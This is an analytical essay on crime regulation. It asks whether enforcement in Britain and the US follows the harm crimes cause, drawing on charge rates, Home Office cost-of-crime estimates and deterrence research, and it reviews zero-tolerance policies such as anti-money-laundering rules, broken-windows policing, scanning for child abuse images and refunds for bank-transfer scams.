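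The FSA's reasoning resembles HSE's, but the FSA gave no equivalent of 1 in 10,000. It said that some failures were tolerable but not how many, or of what size. In 2007 customers queued to withdraw their savings from Northern Rock, a large mortgage lender, in the first run on a British bank for well over a century. The FSA's own auditors later found that it had supervised the bank inadequately and had allowed three years between full assessments. Northern Rock was the kind of failure that the FSA most wanted to prevent, but in less dramatic cases the public could not tell whether the regulator had reasonably accepted a failure or had missed it. A regulator that says zero failures is impossible can use this as a general excuse unless it also states a measurable limit.

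### Offenders adapt

The main objection to using such limits for crime is that regulators designed them for accidents. Saner's *Imposed Risk Controversies*, for example, analyses only cases in which nobody intends harm. A fraudster, unlike a worn valve, may study the safety system and look for a way around it. If offenders change their methods in response to each defence, last year's crime rate is a poor guide to next year's.

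Suppose a warehouse has two alarms, and each is out of order on one day in 1,000. If the faults are independent, both alarms are out on only one day in a million. But a burglar who has learned to disable one alarm may be able to disable the other in the same way, so the failures are no longer independent and the one-in-a-million figure no longer holds. The burglar will also choose a night when the guard is away. Offenders can also keep trying, and someone with a 1 in 1,000 chance of success at each attempt has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts.

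A defence against one kind of attacker can help another. After the attacks of September 2001, regulators required airlines to fit reinforced cockpit doors to keep hijackers out. In 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot used such a door to lock out his captain and deliberately crashed the aircraft, killing all 150 people on board. The target of one failure in a billion hours does not cover hijackings or deliberate crashes by pilots.

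Defenders of open limits can reply that a limit sets how much harm society will accept and need not be a forecast. If offenders adapt and the harm rises above the limit, the authorities have to do more. European Union rules on online card payments have worked this way since 2019. A payment company may skip the extra identity check on purchases of up to €100 if fraud makes up no more than 0.13% of the value of its payments. For purchases of up to €500, the limit is 0.01%. A company that exceeds its limit for two quarters in a row must bring the check back.

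Suppose the company handles €10 million of payments a quarter and loses €10,000 of that to fraud, or 0.10%. A gang then finds a weakness, and losses rise to €25,000 a quarter. After two such quarters the company has to restore the check, having lost €30,000 more than usual. The rule limited the damage without anyone having to predict what the gang would do. It also spared honest customers some inconvenience while fraud was low.

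Some crimes, such as homicide, are also fairly predictable, because many people commit them separately and few study the authorities' defences. The latest yearly total for England and Wales is about one death per 120,000 residents, which would be within HSE's tolerable region. This comparison suggests how an open limit could work for policing murder. The state would publish the rate, treat a rise above some level as intolerable, and still have to adopt any further precaution whose cost was not grossly disproportionate. Murder itself would not become a tolerable activity, since it brings no benefit of the kind HSE weighs.

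The reply is much weaker for a rare attack that could kill thousands. Authorities cannot wait for two bad quarters before they respond, and they have few past cases to estimate the risk from. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) propose risk thresholds that would cover deliberate misuse of AI, but they warn that estimates for rare or novel catastrophes may give a very broad range instead of a clear line. If experts put the yearly chance of an attack somewhere between 1 in 100 and 1 in 100,000, authorities cannot use a limit of 1 in 5,000 to decide whether to act.

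Nuclear security officials avoid the estimate by describing the attackers a site must be able to defeat, including their numbers, their weapons and any help from inside. The operator then has to show that its guards and barriers would stop them. Officials can update this description, called the "design basis threat", as attackers change, but governments keep its details secret because attackers could use them to work out what they would need to succeed.

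Publishing a limit can cause trouble with petty crime too. In 2014 Parliament made shop thefts of goods worth £200 or less a matter mainly for magistrates' courts. These thefts remained illegal, but retailers complained that thieves, and some police officers, treated £200 as a threshold below which nobody would act. In 2025 the government introduced a bill to repeal the rule. It is uncertain how much the rule increased theft, but a limit on total theft would have carried less risk of encouraging it than a threshold for each offence, since no individual thief could use such a limit to tell whether the police would respond.

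## Does enforcement follow the size of the harm?

Shop theft does less harm than almost any other crime that police in England and Wales record, yet 23.2% of the cases recorded in the year to March 2026 had led to a charge by the end of that period. The figure was 5.0% for residential burglary and 3.4% for rape. Economists who follow Becker would expect police to work hardest on crimes that do great harm and are easy to detect, while sociologists who follow Sutherland would expect them to work hardest where the victims have influence and the offenders have none. To test either claim, we need to know how many offences occur, what the police do about them and how much harm they cause.

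### Offences, outcomes and police time

| Offence | US offences, 2025 | US clearance rate | Offences in England and Wales | Charge rate | Share of police crime work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murder | 14,000 | 66.5% | 512 | 61.5% | 6.6% |
| Rape | 123,000 | 32.9% (2019) | 75,000 | 3.4% | 7.5% |
| Robbery | 169,000 | 30.5% (2019) | 87,000 | 10.5% | 2.4% |
| Burglary | 662,000 | 14.1% (2019) | 327,000 | 5.0% | 4.8% |
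| Vehicle theft | 673,000 | 13.8% (2019) | 596,000 | 2.8% | 4.8% |
| Fraud | 905,000 | – | 4.4 million | Under 0.5% | 3.5% |
| Tax evasion | No count | – | No count | – | – |

The American counts are calculated from the FBI's crime rates for 2025, except the fraud count, which covers only offences reported to police agencies that use the FBI's newer recording system. The FBI's summary for 2025 gives clearance rates only for violent crime (47.4%) and property crime (17.4%) as groups, so for every offence except murder the table uses FBI clearance rates from 2019, the last year before the pandemic. These are probably too low for robbery and burglary, because clearance rates for both were the highest in decades in 2025, according to Asher (2026), *Summarizing a Historic 2025 Crime Report with Charts & Tables*. The figure for rape is probably too high, because its clearance rate fell by 27% between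 2014 and 2024, according to the CSG Justice Center's *How State Policymakers Can Increase Violent Crime Solve Rates*.

For England and Wales, the counts of murder, rape and robbery are recorded offences. The other counts are survey estimates from the Office for National Statistics, and the vehicle figure includes thefts from vehicles. The charge rates are the Home Office's for the year to March 2026, but the fraud rate is a year older because the Home Office left fraud out of its latest edition while the new reporting service is being established.

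The last column comes from the Home Office's *Police costs methodology* (2025). Frontline officers and staff in 35 of the 43 police forces wrote down what they did during one week in February 2023, and the Home Office worked out what their time cost. Fraud took up 3.5% of the cost of work on specific crimes. The true share may differ, because London's Metropolitan Police did not take part and the survey left out the regional units that investigate organised crime, including some fraud. A parliamentary committee reported in 2022 that fraud received 2% of police funding. Either figure is tiny beside fraud's share of crime, which was 45% of all offences in the survey for the year to September 2025, according to the Home Office. (American police do not report their hours by offence to the FBI.)

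The American clearance rates fit a harm-based account fairly well, since police clear more murders than rapes and more rapes than burglaries. But victims of violence, unlike victims of burglary, usually see the offender, so the same order would appear if police solved whichever crimes were easiest. Becker faced this problem with his figures from the 1960s. In New York City Council figures for one quarter of 2024, the clearance rate was 56% for robbery and 44% for rape, although rape is the more serious crime.

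In the table for England and Wales, charge rates seem to follow the size of the harm only at the top and bottom. Homicide has by far the highest charge rate and fraud the lowest, but rape has a lower rate than robbery, burglary and shop theft. The Home Office suggests that shop theft produces more charges than other thefts because shops have cameras and staff sometimes detain the thief.

Robbery provides a cleaner comparison because, by the Home Office's estimates, robbing a business does about as much harm as robbing a person. Yet 18.7% of business robberies led to a charge, compared with 6.2% of personal ones. Police also typically took 42 days to reach a charge in a business case and 101 in a personal one. Harm can't explain the threefold difference in charge rates. Cameras may explain some of it, and so may victims withdrawing their support, which happened in 22.4% of personal robberies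 and 14.0% of business ones.

Charge rates also change when harm does not. Across all crimes with a direct victim, the rate fell from 11.1% in the year to March 2016 to 4.6% six years later, and has since risen to 7.3%. Some of the fall came from better recording of minor violence, which added many cases that were unlikely to end in a charge. Still, it is very unlikely that the harm of the average crime more than halved in six years and then rose again.

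### What the Home Office thinks a crime costs

The British government has estimated the costs of crimes since 2000. Haslam, Acres and colleagues published the latest full set of estimates in May 2026, in *Economic and social costs of crime 2019 to 2020*, but most of the data are from the year before the pandemic. The Home Office's *Economic and social cost of crime* (2026) updates the police costs using the police activity survey, and the fraud estimates using a new study of fraud in 2023–24.

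The estimates combine what people spend to guard against crime, on burglar alarms for example, with the consequences for victims and the cost of the police, courts and prisons. The largest item for crimes against individuals is physical and emotional harm. Analysts estimate how likely a crime is to cause each kind of injury, how much that injury reduces a person's quality of life and for how long. They then convert the loss into money using a standard value for a year of good health.

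The published totals are a misleading measure of harm here because they include spending on police, courts and prisons. That spending makes up £1.13 million of the Home Office's £3.83 million total for a homicide. If the police spent more on murder, the official cost of a murder would rise, and enforcement would appear to follow harm even if officers had chosen their cases at random. The next table therefore counts only the consequences for victims.

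| Offence | Harm per offence | Offences a year | Total harm | Police cost per offence | Police cost per £100 of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homicide | £2,637,190 | 673 | £1.8 billion | £498,020 | £19 |
| Rape | £38,100 | 164,070 | £6.3 billion | £1,670 | £4 |
| Theft of a vehicle | £14,960 | 80,000 | £1.2 billion | £1,170 | £8 |
| Robbery of a person | £8,560 | 164,610 | £1.4 billion | £1,360 | £16 |
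| Domestic burglary | £5,510 | 582,000 | £3.2 billion | £510 | £9 |
| Fraud against a person | £2,260 | 3.2 million | £7.2 billion | £60 | £3 |

The counts include unreported offences. The fraud figure is in 2023–24 prices and the others are in 2019–20 prices, so inflation accounts for about a sixth of the fraud total. After adjusting for this, fraud and rape each cause around £6 billion of harm a year, more than three times as much as homicide. Per pound of harm, police spend about a fifth as much on rape or fraud as on homicide, and about a quarter as much as on robbery.

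Becker's rule concerns what spending another pound would achieve, so the figures in the last column need not be equal. If police could do nothing about fraud, spending even £3 per £100 of harm would be too much. But large differences are a reason to ask whether the next pound would do more good elsewhere.

Some of these numbers are uncertain. The previous estimates of police costs relied on data from 2006–07, and replacing them raised the estimate for a homicide from £11,710 to £498,020 and cut the estimate for a rape from £7,480 to £1,670. Costs also vary between police forces. A quarter of forces spent less than about £331,000 on each homicide and a quarter spent more than £912,000, so the £19 could easily be £11 or £30.

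Haslam and colleagues probably underestimate the harm of rape. They assume that even its longest-lasting effects, such as alcohol abuse and eating disorders, end after five years, and they leave out fear and distress among victims' families. They also count the whole value of stolen property as a loss and, unlike Becker, give no weight to the thief's gain, which makes theft and fraud look more harmful than they would in his formula.

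### Asking the public instead

Researchers have also asked people how serious they think different crimes are. The largest such study, the *National Survey of Crime Severity* (1985) by the criminologist Marvin Wolfgang and colleagues, reported the answers of about 60,000 Americans interviewed in 1977. Interviewers gave the theft of a bicycle a score of 10 and asked people to rate other crimes in proportion, so a crime twice as serious would score 20. After the researchers rescaled the answers, a man stabbing his wife to death scored 39.2, a rape with no other injury 25.8, and a $1,000 burglary of a home 9.6.

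These scores reflect blame as well as harm. A bomb that killed 20 people scored 72.1, but a factory that knowingly polluted a city's water and killed 20 people scored 39.1, about the same as the man who killed his wife. Respondents also judged each event on its own, without being told how common it was.

In *Willingness-to-Pay for Crime Control Programs*, Mark Cohen and colleagues (2004) asked 1,300 Americans whether they would pay various sums for a programme that would cut one type of crime in their community by 10%. The typical household would pay $100 to $150 a year, with somewhat higher amounts for more serious crimes. These amounts implied that preventing one burglary was worth $25,000, one armed robbery $232,000, one rape or sexual assault $237,000, and one murder $9.7 million.

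The prices differ by a factor of nearly 400, although the amounts households offered differed by at most 50%. If 100 million households would each pay $100 to cut burglary by 10%, and that meant 400,000 fewer burglaries, they would be offering $10 billion in total, or $25,000 per burglary prevented. If they would each pay $150 to cut murder by 10%, and that meant 1,550 fewer murders, the price would be $9.7 million per murder prevented. Most of the gap therefore arises because murders are rare, and respondents may not have known how rare. Respondents who would pay about $100 for any worthwhile programme against crime would produce similar results.

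The three methods disagree greatly about how much worse one crime is than another:

| Method | Murder compared with rape | Rape compared with burglary |
|---|---|---|
| Home Office harm to victims | 69 times | 7 times |
| Willingness to pay | 41 times | 9 times |
| Seriousness ratings | 1.5 times | 2.7 times |

All three sources put murder first, rape second and burglary third. This order is therefore fairly safe to rely on, but an exact ratio, such as murder being 69 times as bad as rape, is not. Neither survey of the public gives a price for fraud, so its rank depends mainly on the Home Office's figures.

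### Do millions of small frauds add up?

Most frauds cost the victim little. The Office for National Statistics found that in the year to March 2025, 70% of victims who lost money lost less than £250, 19% lost between £250 and £999, and 11% lost £1,000 or more. Victims said they had not been affected at all in 40% of incidents, and the most common emotional reaction was annoyance. It is sensible for a police officer to leave a £60 card fraud to the bank and respond to a stabbing instead.

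But larger frauds probably account for most of the money lost. About three million incidents involved a loss. Even if everyone in the lowest group had lost the full £250, their losses would total only about £525 million. The top 11% includes about 30,000 people who lost at least £10,000 and another 300,000 who lost at least £1,000. Together, they lost at least £600 million. So a rule that ignored every loss under £250 would exclude most fraud cases but less than half of the money lost.

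The number of very large losses is uncertain. Using the previous year's survey, the Home Office estimated that 3% of cases with a loss, or about 75,000 incidents, involved losses of £10,000 or more. Few people in a general survey have suffered such a fraud, so the estimate can jump from year to year. Even if there were only 30,000 of these frauds, and each of the 3,631 people sentenced for fraud in the year to September 2025 had committed a different one, no one would have been sentenced for about 26,000 of them.

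An offender who takes little from each victim can also do a lot of harm in total. Suppose a gang takes £100 from each of 5,000 people, and a £60,000 investigation would stop it from doing the same again. An officer who saw only one report would close the case because the loss was £100. If the officer could see all 5,000 reports, the investigation would easily pass the economists' test, because it would prevent £500,000 of losses. Combining reports rarely makes this much difference for burglary, because few burglars can enter thousands of homes in a month.

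In Wolfgang's survey, raising the value of stolen property from $100 to $10,000 only about tripled the seriousness score. If these scores are added, a hundred thefts of $100 are more than 30 times as serious as one theft of $10,000, although the total stolen is the same. Respondents were not asked to add anything up, and few people would accept that conclusion. But the survey does not support the idea that a loss stops mattering when an offender spreads it across many victims.

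Critics of the police can also overstate their case, since much of the gap between spending and harm exists because victims don't report the crime. Law enforcement spent £60 on each of 3.2 million frauds in 2023–24, or about £190 million in total. Individuals and small firms made roughly 310,000 reports to Action Fraud that year, so it spent about £600 per report. By comparison, police spent £640 on each recorded vehicle offence and £330 on each shop theft in 2022–23, according to Home Office figures. Fraud does not look especially neglected on this measure, although people who report a fraud have probably lost more than those who don't, and their cases may need more work.

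Prevention also happens outside the police. For each fraud against an individual, the Home Office estimates that £270 is spent on precautions, £220 on the response of banks and other firms, and £140 on police, courts and prisons. For homicide, the state's response costs 16 times as much as private precautions. Society may reasonably leave fraud to companies that can block a payment in a second, because investigations are slow. According to the Home Office, fraud cases take more than 626 days to reach a charge, compared with 80 for the average case. More than two thirds of fraud cases have an international element, and if police break up a gang in another country, another may replace it.

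Low harm per case therefore justifies closing most small cases when each is judged on its own, but not ignoring the patterns among them or treating a £20,000 loss like a £60 one. Skidmore's finding that police have no common way to rank fraud cases by harm matters more than the low charge rate. Even a government that had weighed the harm of fraud carefully might charge few fraudsters, but it would want to know which frauds did the most damage.

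### Rape

Rape is a harder case for any account based on harm, because each offence is serious. All three methods rank it second only to murder among the crimes they compare, and it also does a great deal of harm in total. Yet a recorded rape is no more likely than a recorded burglary to end in a charge, even after allowing for the time that investigations take. The 2019–20 estimates imply that police recorded one rape in every 2.8. Of the rapes recorded in the year to March 2025, 5.2% have so far led to a charge. If police still record the same share of rapes as in 2019–20, that is fewer than 2% of all rapes.

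Police effort matches the harm more closely than these results do. Forces spent £5,110 on each recorded rape in 2022–23, compared with £2,100 on a robbery and £1,250 on a domestic burglary. Rape took up more than twice as much police time as fraud. The spending contradicts the impression, from charge rates alone, that police cared more about burglary than rape.

Police spending still rises more slowly than harm. The Home Office estimates that a rape does about four and a half times as much harm as a robbery, but police spend less than two and a half times as much on it. To spend as much relative to harm as they do on robbery, they would have to spend about £9,300 on each recorded rape. If the Home Office has undervalued the lasting effects of rape, the shortfall is larger.

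Becker's model can accommodate this because it includes the cost of detection. In most rape cases the police know who the suspect is, and the difficulty is proving what happened. For rapes recorded in the year to March 2025, the share that officers had closed because of evidential difficulties rose from 47.5% to 68.4% in twelve months. When proof is so hard, extra money might produce few extra charges. The model would then predict a low charge rate and heavy sentences for the few who are convicted, as in English law.

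However, some evidence suggests that more effort would help. Of the sexual offences police recorded in the year to March 2022, 2.9% had led to a charge by the end of that year. The equivalent figure for the latest year is 4.7%. The Home Office describes a concerted effort to improve rape investigations over this period. The timing suggests that police could have proved more cases earlier, although charge rates for other crimes rose as well. A harm-based account can explain why rape is charged less often than murder, but it does not easily explain why forces took so long to try harder.

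### Tax evasion

Tax authorities estimate the tax gap, the difference between the tax that people and companies owe and what they pay on time, rather than counting individual acts of evasion. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) projected a gap of $696 billion for 2022. HM Revenue and Customs, the British tax authority, put the UK's at £46.8 billion for 2023–24, or 5.3% of the tax due. These totals include honest mistakes and tax left unpaid by firms that went bankrupt, so deliberate evasion is much smaller. The British estimate of evasion for 2022–23 was £5.5 billion.

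Tax audits are rare. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the IRS examined 0.9% of individual tax returns for 2010 and 0.25% of those for 2019. Most audits end in a bill for the missing tax rather than a criminal charge, so these rates don't measure how often people are charged.

Tax compliance depends heavily on how much the authority knows about people's income. The IRS estimates that people fail to report about 1% of wages, which employers report to it and withhold tax from, but 55% of income that no third party reports, such as the takings of many small businesses. Employer reporting makes wages nearly impossible to hide, even if nobody is prosecuted. It also means that the people who can evade tax are mostly business owners rather than employees.

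Tax is the one area where researchers have come close to measuring what an extra dollar of enforcement achieves. *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution* (Boning, Hendren and colleagues, 2023) estimates that an extra dollar spent auditing Americans in the top tenth of incomes brings in more than $12, including what those taxpayers pay in later years because the audit made them more careful. For people with below-average incomes, the figure is about $5. An agency that wanted to raise the most money would move audits from poor to rich taxpayers until the two figures were equal, and would also hire more auditors.

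The $12 is a transfer from the taxpayer to the government, so not all of it is a gain to society. Becker would count only the wider benefits, such as lower taxes for honest people and less effort wasted on evasion. But with returns this high, falling audit rates are hard to explain by the cost of enforcement alone.

### How the four views fare

The economists' view correctly predicts that police will put the most effort into each homicide and little into each fraud. It also explains the high charge rate for shop theft, because those cases are easy to prove. It fits the evidence less well in assuming that authorities weigh harm against expense. British fraud investigators have no common measure of harm, and American audits bring in far more than they cost. Officials seem to respond much more consistently to the cost of a case than to the harm.

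People who refuse to weigh grave wrongs against cost are mainly saying what the state should do. But if officials shared their view, we would expect murder and rape to receive far more police spending than their measured harm would justify. Homicide gets about £19 of police spending per £100 of harm, only slightly more than robbery. The £2.6 million value placed on each death, which itself reflects how highly people value life, is therefore enough to explain most of homicide's priority without a special rule. Rape gets £4 per £100 of harm, the opposite of what their view would recommend.

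The evidence that enforcement follows power is mixed. Robberies of businesses lead to charges more often than robberies of individuals, and rich Americans escape audits that would raise many times their cost. The decline in white-collar prosecutions and the lower clearance rate for killings of Black Americans also suggest that enforcement favours the powerful. But fraud doesn't fit this pattern well. In the Office for National Statistics's survey, people in households with incomes of £52,000 or more were more likely to be victims of fraud than people in households with less than £10,400, and graduates were more likely to be victims than people without qualifications. If police favoured the well-off, they would pursue fraud harder than they do. The sociologists' claim about visibility explains fraud better, since card fraud usually involves no contact between victim and offender and many losses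 are small enough to overlook.

Supporters of open limits expect authorities to behave differently once they have made a public commitment, though they make no prediction about today's charge rates. British police chiefs have committed forces to attending every home burglary. In the latest year, 5.9% of home burglaries led to a charge, against 2.4% of burglaries of sheds and other unconnected buildings, and police typically kept the home cases open for 23 days instead of 5. Burglars may leave more evidence in a home, so these differences only weakly support the expectation. Burglary also fell from 582,000 offences in 2019–20 to 327,000 in a recent survey, while the great majority of burglars escaped a charge. As with computer misuse, that improvement would show up against a limit on residual harm but not against a target for charges.

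Better data could settle several of these disputes. The police activity survey measured hours for each type of crime but did not follow individual cases, so nobody can tell whether officers spent longer on a £20,000 fraud than on a £200 one. Forces could record the hours, the victim's loss and the quality of the evidence for each case. They could also run a trial, investigating a random sample of the many fraud, burglary and robbery cases they now close because they narrowly fail the tests for investigation. Researchers could then compare the cost with the number of later offences prevented. A much higher return for fraud than for burglary would mean that police were neglecting fraud by the economists' standard, while similar returns would suggest that the present division of effort is roughly right.

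## What happens when authorities aim for zero

If police close most frauds and burglaries without a charge, an obvious remedy is to act on every case. Authorities have tried something close to this with money laundering, street disorder and images of child abuse. Britain instead made payment firms refund victims of bank-transfer scams. How well these policies work depends partly on whether offenders respond to the risk of arrest.

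### What deters offenders

The criminologist Daniel Nagin reviewed the research in *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) and concluded, much as Becker had, that the chance of getting caught matters much more than the length of the sentence. The evidence mostly concerns the risk of arrest. Researchers know less about the effect of raising the chance that an arrest leads to conviction.

Harsher sentences sometimes reduce crime, but usually only slightly or at great expense. In Florida, offenders face much longer sentences from their 18th birthday, yet David Lee and Justin McCrary found that offending fell by only about 2% at that age. Under California's "three strikes" law, people with two serious convictions faced at least 25 years in prison for any further felony. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok compared them with people who had been tried for two such crimes but convicted of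 only one. They found that the threat of the longer sentence reduced felony arrests by 17–20%, at a cost of about $148,000 in extra imprisonment for each crime prevented.

More recent work from Denmark supports Nagin's view of certainty. In 2005 the country began adding many more suspects to its DNA database, which made them easier to identify if they offended again but did not lengthen their sentences. Anne Sofie Tegner Anker, Jennifer Doleac and Rasmus Landersø found that being added to the database cut reoffending in the following year by up to 42%.

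Nagin also distinguishes between officers whose presence prevents crime and detectives who solve it afterwards. An officer standing outside a shop, for example, can prevent a robbery without arresting anyone. The evidence that police deter crime is stronger for officers' presence than for detectives' investigations. A government could therefore considerably increase the share of crimes that lead to a charge without reducing crime much, and burglary in England and Wales has fallen steeply while charges remained rare.

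A judge in Hawaii tried near-zero tolerance on a small scale in 2004. Under his programme, HOPE, people on probation took random drug tests, and every failed test or missed appointment quickly led to a few days in jail. In ordinary probation, officers tended to overlook many violations and then ask for a long sentence. In a randomised trial in Honolulu, Angela Hawken and Mark Kleiman found that people on HOPE were 55% less likely than those on ordinary probation to be arrested for a new crime within a year. But a larger trial of more than 1,500 people in four other states found no clear overall reduction in reoffending. Courts can punish every violation of a simple rule if a cheap test detects it, but doing so may not reduce crime.

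### Money laundering

Money laundering means making the proceeds of crime look lawful. Most countries require banks to check who their customers are, monitor their payments, and report suspicious activity to the authorities. In Britain, a bank employee who has good reason to suspect laundering and fails to report it can go to prison for up to five years.

These duties have recovered very little criminal money. In *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?* (2020), Ronald Pol estimated that authorities worldwide intercept about $3 billion of the $3 trillion that criminals make each year, or 0.1%. He put the cost to banks and other businesses at about $300 billion, a hundred times the amount recovered. Europol, the EU's police agency, had earlier estimated that European authorities froze 2.2% of criminal proceeds between 2010 and 2014 and confiscated 1.1%. In its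 2022 proposal for a new law on asset recovery, the European Commission gave similar figures, with 2% frozen and 1% confiscated out of at least €139 billion a year. The Commission may have relied partly on Europol's work, so the similarity is weak evidence that recovery rates had not changed.

Nobody can measure criminal income accurately, and Pol's compliance costs come from industry surveys. But even if criminals made half as much as he assumed and authorities recovered ten times as much, the share recovered would be only 2%. His comparison of costs with recoveries is less convincing. As Stigler pointed out about forged banknotes, the benefit of enforcement is the crime it prevents, and the money that officials seize may be a small part of that. Laundering controls may deter some crimes and help detectives prove others, but researchers have no good estimate of how much.

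The penalties also encourage banks to report too much. Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that a payment is criminal and that the bank will be fined £5 million if it doesn't report it. The expected fine is £500, so the bank should file a report that costs £50 to write, even though 9,999 of every 10,000 such reports will be useless. The economist Előd Takáts called this problem "crying wolf", because investigators can miss the useful reports among the rest. In 2017 Europol found that authorities investigated only about 10% of the reports they received.

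Some of the burden falls on customers. British banks closed about 343,000 accounts over concerns about financial crime in 2021–22, up from about 45,000 five years earlier, according to figures from the Financial Conduct Authority. Many of those customers may have been criminals, but banks often refuse to explain a closure, so customers have trouble challenging mistakes. In 2013 Barclays decided to close the accounts of many small money-transfer firms because that was cheaper than finding out which of them were honest. One of the firms was Dahabshiil, which carried a large share of the money that Somalis abroad sent to their families.

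Large banks have also neglected these duties for years. In 2024 TD Bank pleaded guilty in the United States and paid roughly $3 billion in penalties after failing to monitor $18.3 trillion of payments, 92% of its total over about six years. So the rules can burden honest customers at one bank while another bank barely checks its payments.

### Zero-tolerance policing

In 1982 James Q. Wilson and George Kelling argued in *Broken Windows* that visible disorder, such as vandalism or public drinking, leads to serious crime because it suggests that nobody is in control. New York's police adopted a version of this idea in 1994 and arrested many more people for minor offences. Murders in the city fell from more than 1,900 in 1993 to fewer than 650 in 1998.

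Kelling and William Sousa compared the city's police precincts and found that violent crime fell most where arrests for minor offences rose most. They estimated that about 28 extra arrests prevented one violent crime. Bernard Harcourt and Jens Ludwig (2006) re-analysed the data and found that crime had risen most in those same precincts during the crack epidemic of the late 1980s.

In a hypothetical example, robberies rise from 100 to 300 in one precinct during the epidemic and from 100 to 150 in another. When the epidemic ends, both return to 100, so robberies fall by 200 in the first precinct and by 50 in the second. If police had made most of their extra arrests in the first precinct because it had more crime, the arrests would seem to explain its larger fall even if they had no effect. When Harcourt and Ludwig accounted for the earlier rise, the apparent benefit of the arrests disappeared.

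They also looked at a housing experiment in New York and four other cities, in which about 4,600 poor families entered a lottery for help to move to better neighbourhoods. Families who moved to less disorderly areas did not commit less crime. The experiment tests a different part of the theory, the effect of disorder rather than of arrests.

A study by Hope Corman and Naci Mocan is more favourable to New York's police. It followed the whole city over time and found that 10% more arrests for minor offences reduced robberies by about 3%, but had no effect on murder or assault. When officers sharply cut such arrests in protest in the winter of 2014–15, Christopher Sullivan and Zachary O'Keeffe found that reports of major crime fell by 3–6%. Chalfin and colleagues replied that crime had not fallen most in the neighbourhoods where officers cut back most. The slowdown therefore gives no good reason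 to think that minor arrests cause serious crime, but it is also hard to reconcile with the claim that they prevent much of it.

The criminologist Anthony Braga and colleagues (2015) reviewed 30 tests of policing aimed at disorder, from New York and elsewhere, and found that on average it reduced crime modestly. The benefit came from programmes in which police worked with residents and other agencies to fix problems at particular places, for example by clearing a vacant lot or improving the lighting. Programmes that relied on arresting disorderly people had no reliable effect. An update in 2024 found the same pattern. In an earlier trial in Lowell, Massachusetts, Braga and Brenda Bond randomly chose 17 of 34 high-crime places to receive policing aimed at disorder. Calls to the police from those places fell by about a fifth compared with the others, and changes to the places contributed more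 than arrests did.

Aggressive policing also affected many people who had done nothing wrong. New York police stopped people 4.4 million times between January 2004 and June 2012, and 88% of the stops led to neither an arrest nor a summons. Officers frisked someone in about half of the stops and found a weapon in 1.5% of those frisks. In 2013 a federal judge ruled that the city was violating the Constitution. Recorded stops dropped from about 686,000 in 2011 to fewer than 12,000 in 2017, and murders fell from 515 to 292. Other things changed too, but the city did not need stops on that scale to keep murder falling.

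Prosecuting every minor offence can even worsen offenders' later conduct. In Boston, chance largely determined whether a defendant's case went to a strict or a lenient prosecutor. Amanda Agan, Jennifer Doleac and Anna Harvey used this to study people on the borderline of prosecution for minor, non-violent offences. Dropping the case roughly halved their likelihood of facing a new criminal complaint over the next two years.

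### Scanning for images of child sexual abuse

Near-zero tolerance has much wider support when the crime is child sexual abuse. Companies search for illegal images in two ways. In the first, software reduces each picture to a short code, called a hash, and compares it with the hashes of images that investigators have confirmed as illegal. PhotoDNA, which Microsoft and the computer scientist Hany Farid developed in 2009, can recognise a copy even after someone has resized it or slightly changed its colours. In the second, a classifier estimates whether a picture shows abuse. Only this method can find new images, including those made with AI.

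Matching known images and classifying new ones have very different error rates. Farid put PhotoDNA's rate at about one false match in 50 billion images, although independent researchers have had little chance to check this. Suppose a service carries a billion images a day, of which 500 are known abuse images and 500 are new ones. At Farid's rate, matching would produce one false alarm every 50 days. Now suppose a classifier finds 90% of the new abuse images and wrongly flags one innocent picture in 1,000. Each day it would find 450 abuse images and flag about a million innocent ones. If it wrongly flagged only one in 100,000, it would still flag about 10,000 innocent pictures a day, and about 96% of its alarms would be false.

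Companies can have employees check the alarms, but then strangers look at private family photographs, and the employees can also be wrong. In 2022 Kashmir Hill of the New York Times described a father in San Francisco who had photographed his young son's swollen genitals because a nurse asked for pictures to show the doctor. Google's classifier flagged the images, and the company closed his account and reported him. Police investigated and cleared him, but Google refused to restore the account, and he lost years of emails and photographs.

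Official figures also suggest that many reports are mistaken or useless. Germany's federal police received about 206,000 reports in 2024 from the US clearing house to which American companies must send suspected abuse images. About 48% concerned nothing illegal under German law. Not all of these were software errors, because American and German laws differ and users report images too. But each one took up an officer's time and exposed somebody's messages to the police.

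Far fewer cases come to light without scanning. Facebook stopped scanning messages in the EU in December 2020 because a change in privacy law had left its legality in doubt. Over the next 18 weeks, the clearing house received 58% fewer reports about the EU. Abuse is very unlikely to have fallen by nearly as much. However, the drop does not measure how many children investigators failed to find, since many reports concern old images that people still share.

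In 2022 the European Commission proposed a permanent law under which authorities could order companies to scan for child sexual abuse material. EU governments agreed on a weaker version without compulsory orders in November 2025, according to eucrim's *CSAM Regulation*. Meanwhile, companies scanned voluntarily under a temporary exemption from privacy law. The European Parliament refused to extend the exemption in March 2026, by 311 votes to 228, and it expired on 3 April.

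In July, Parliament changed course and accepted a new exemption, but excluded messages with end-to-end encryption, which only the sender and recipient can read, according to the European Parliament's *Combating child sexual abuse* (2026). EU governments agreed later that month, so services may scan until April 2028, though apps such as WhatsApp and Signal remain excluded, according to Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026). Leibniz-HBI's *EU Extends Voluntary Chat Control* reports that the revived rules let companies look for known abuse images and videos and analyse text for signs that someone intends to abuse a child.

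Negotiations on the permanent law were still continuing in the summer. *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase* (Meister, 2026) described the main dispute as whether companies may choose to scan all their users or must scan only suspects. Scanning everyone would find offenders whom nobody suspects, but it would search the messages of millions of innocent people. Scanning only suspects would greatly reduce false alarms. Neither approach would reach offenders who use an encrypted service that the law doesn't cover.

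### Refunds for bank-transfer scams

In a bank-transfer scam, which the industry calls authorised push payment fraud, a criminal tricks someone into sending money, for example by posing as a builder or the tax authority. Since October 2024, British payment firms have had to refund most victims, up to £85,000 per claim. The victim's own firm pays the refund, minus a £100 excess if it chooses to deduct one, and then recovers half of what it paid from the firm that received the money.

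The duty did not require more police. Many large banks had already promised to refund victims under a voluntary code, but the firm that held the scammer's account had rarely paid anything. That firm is often well placed to notice that a new account is receiving large sums from strangers and passing the money on.

The Payment Systems Regulator, which introduced the duty, reported £112 million of refunds over nine months in its first-year review in 2025. It said fewer people were making claims and credited firms with stopping more fraud. Its later figures show claims rising during the first 13 months, so that conclusion was probably too early.

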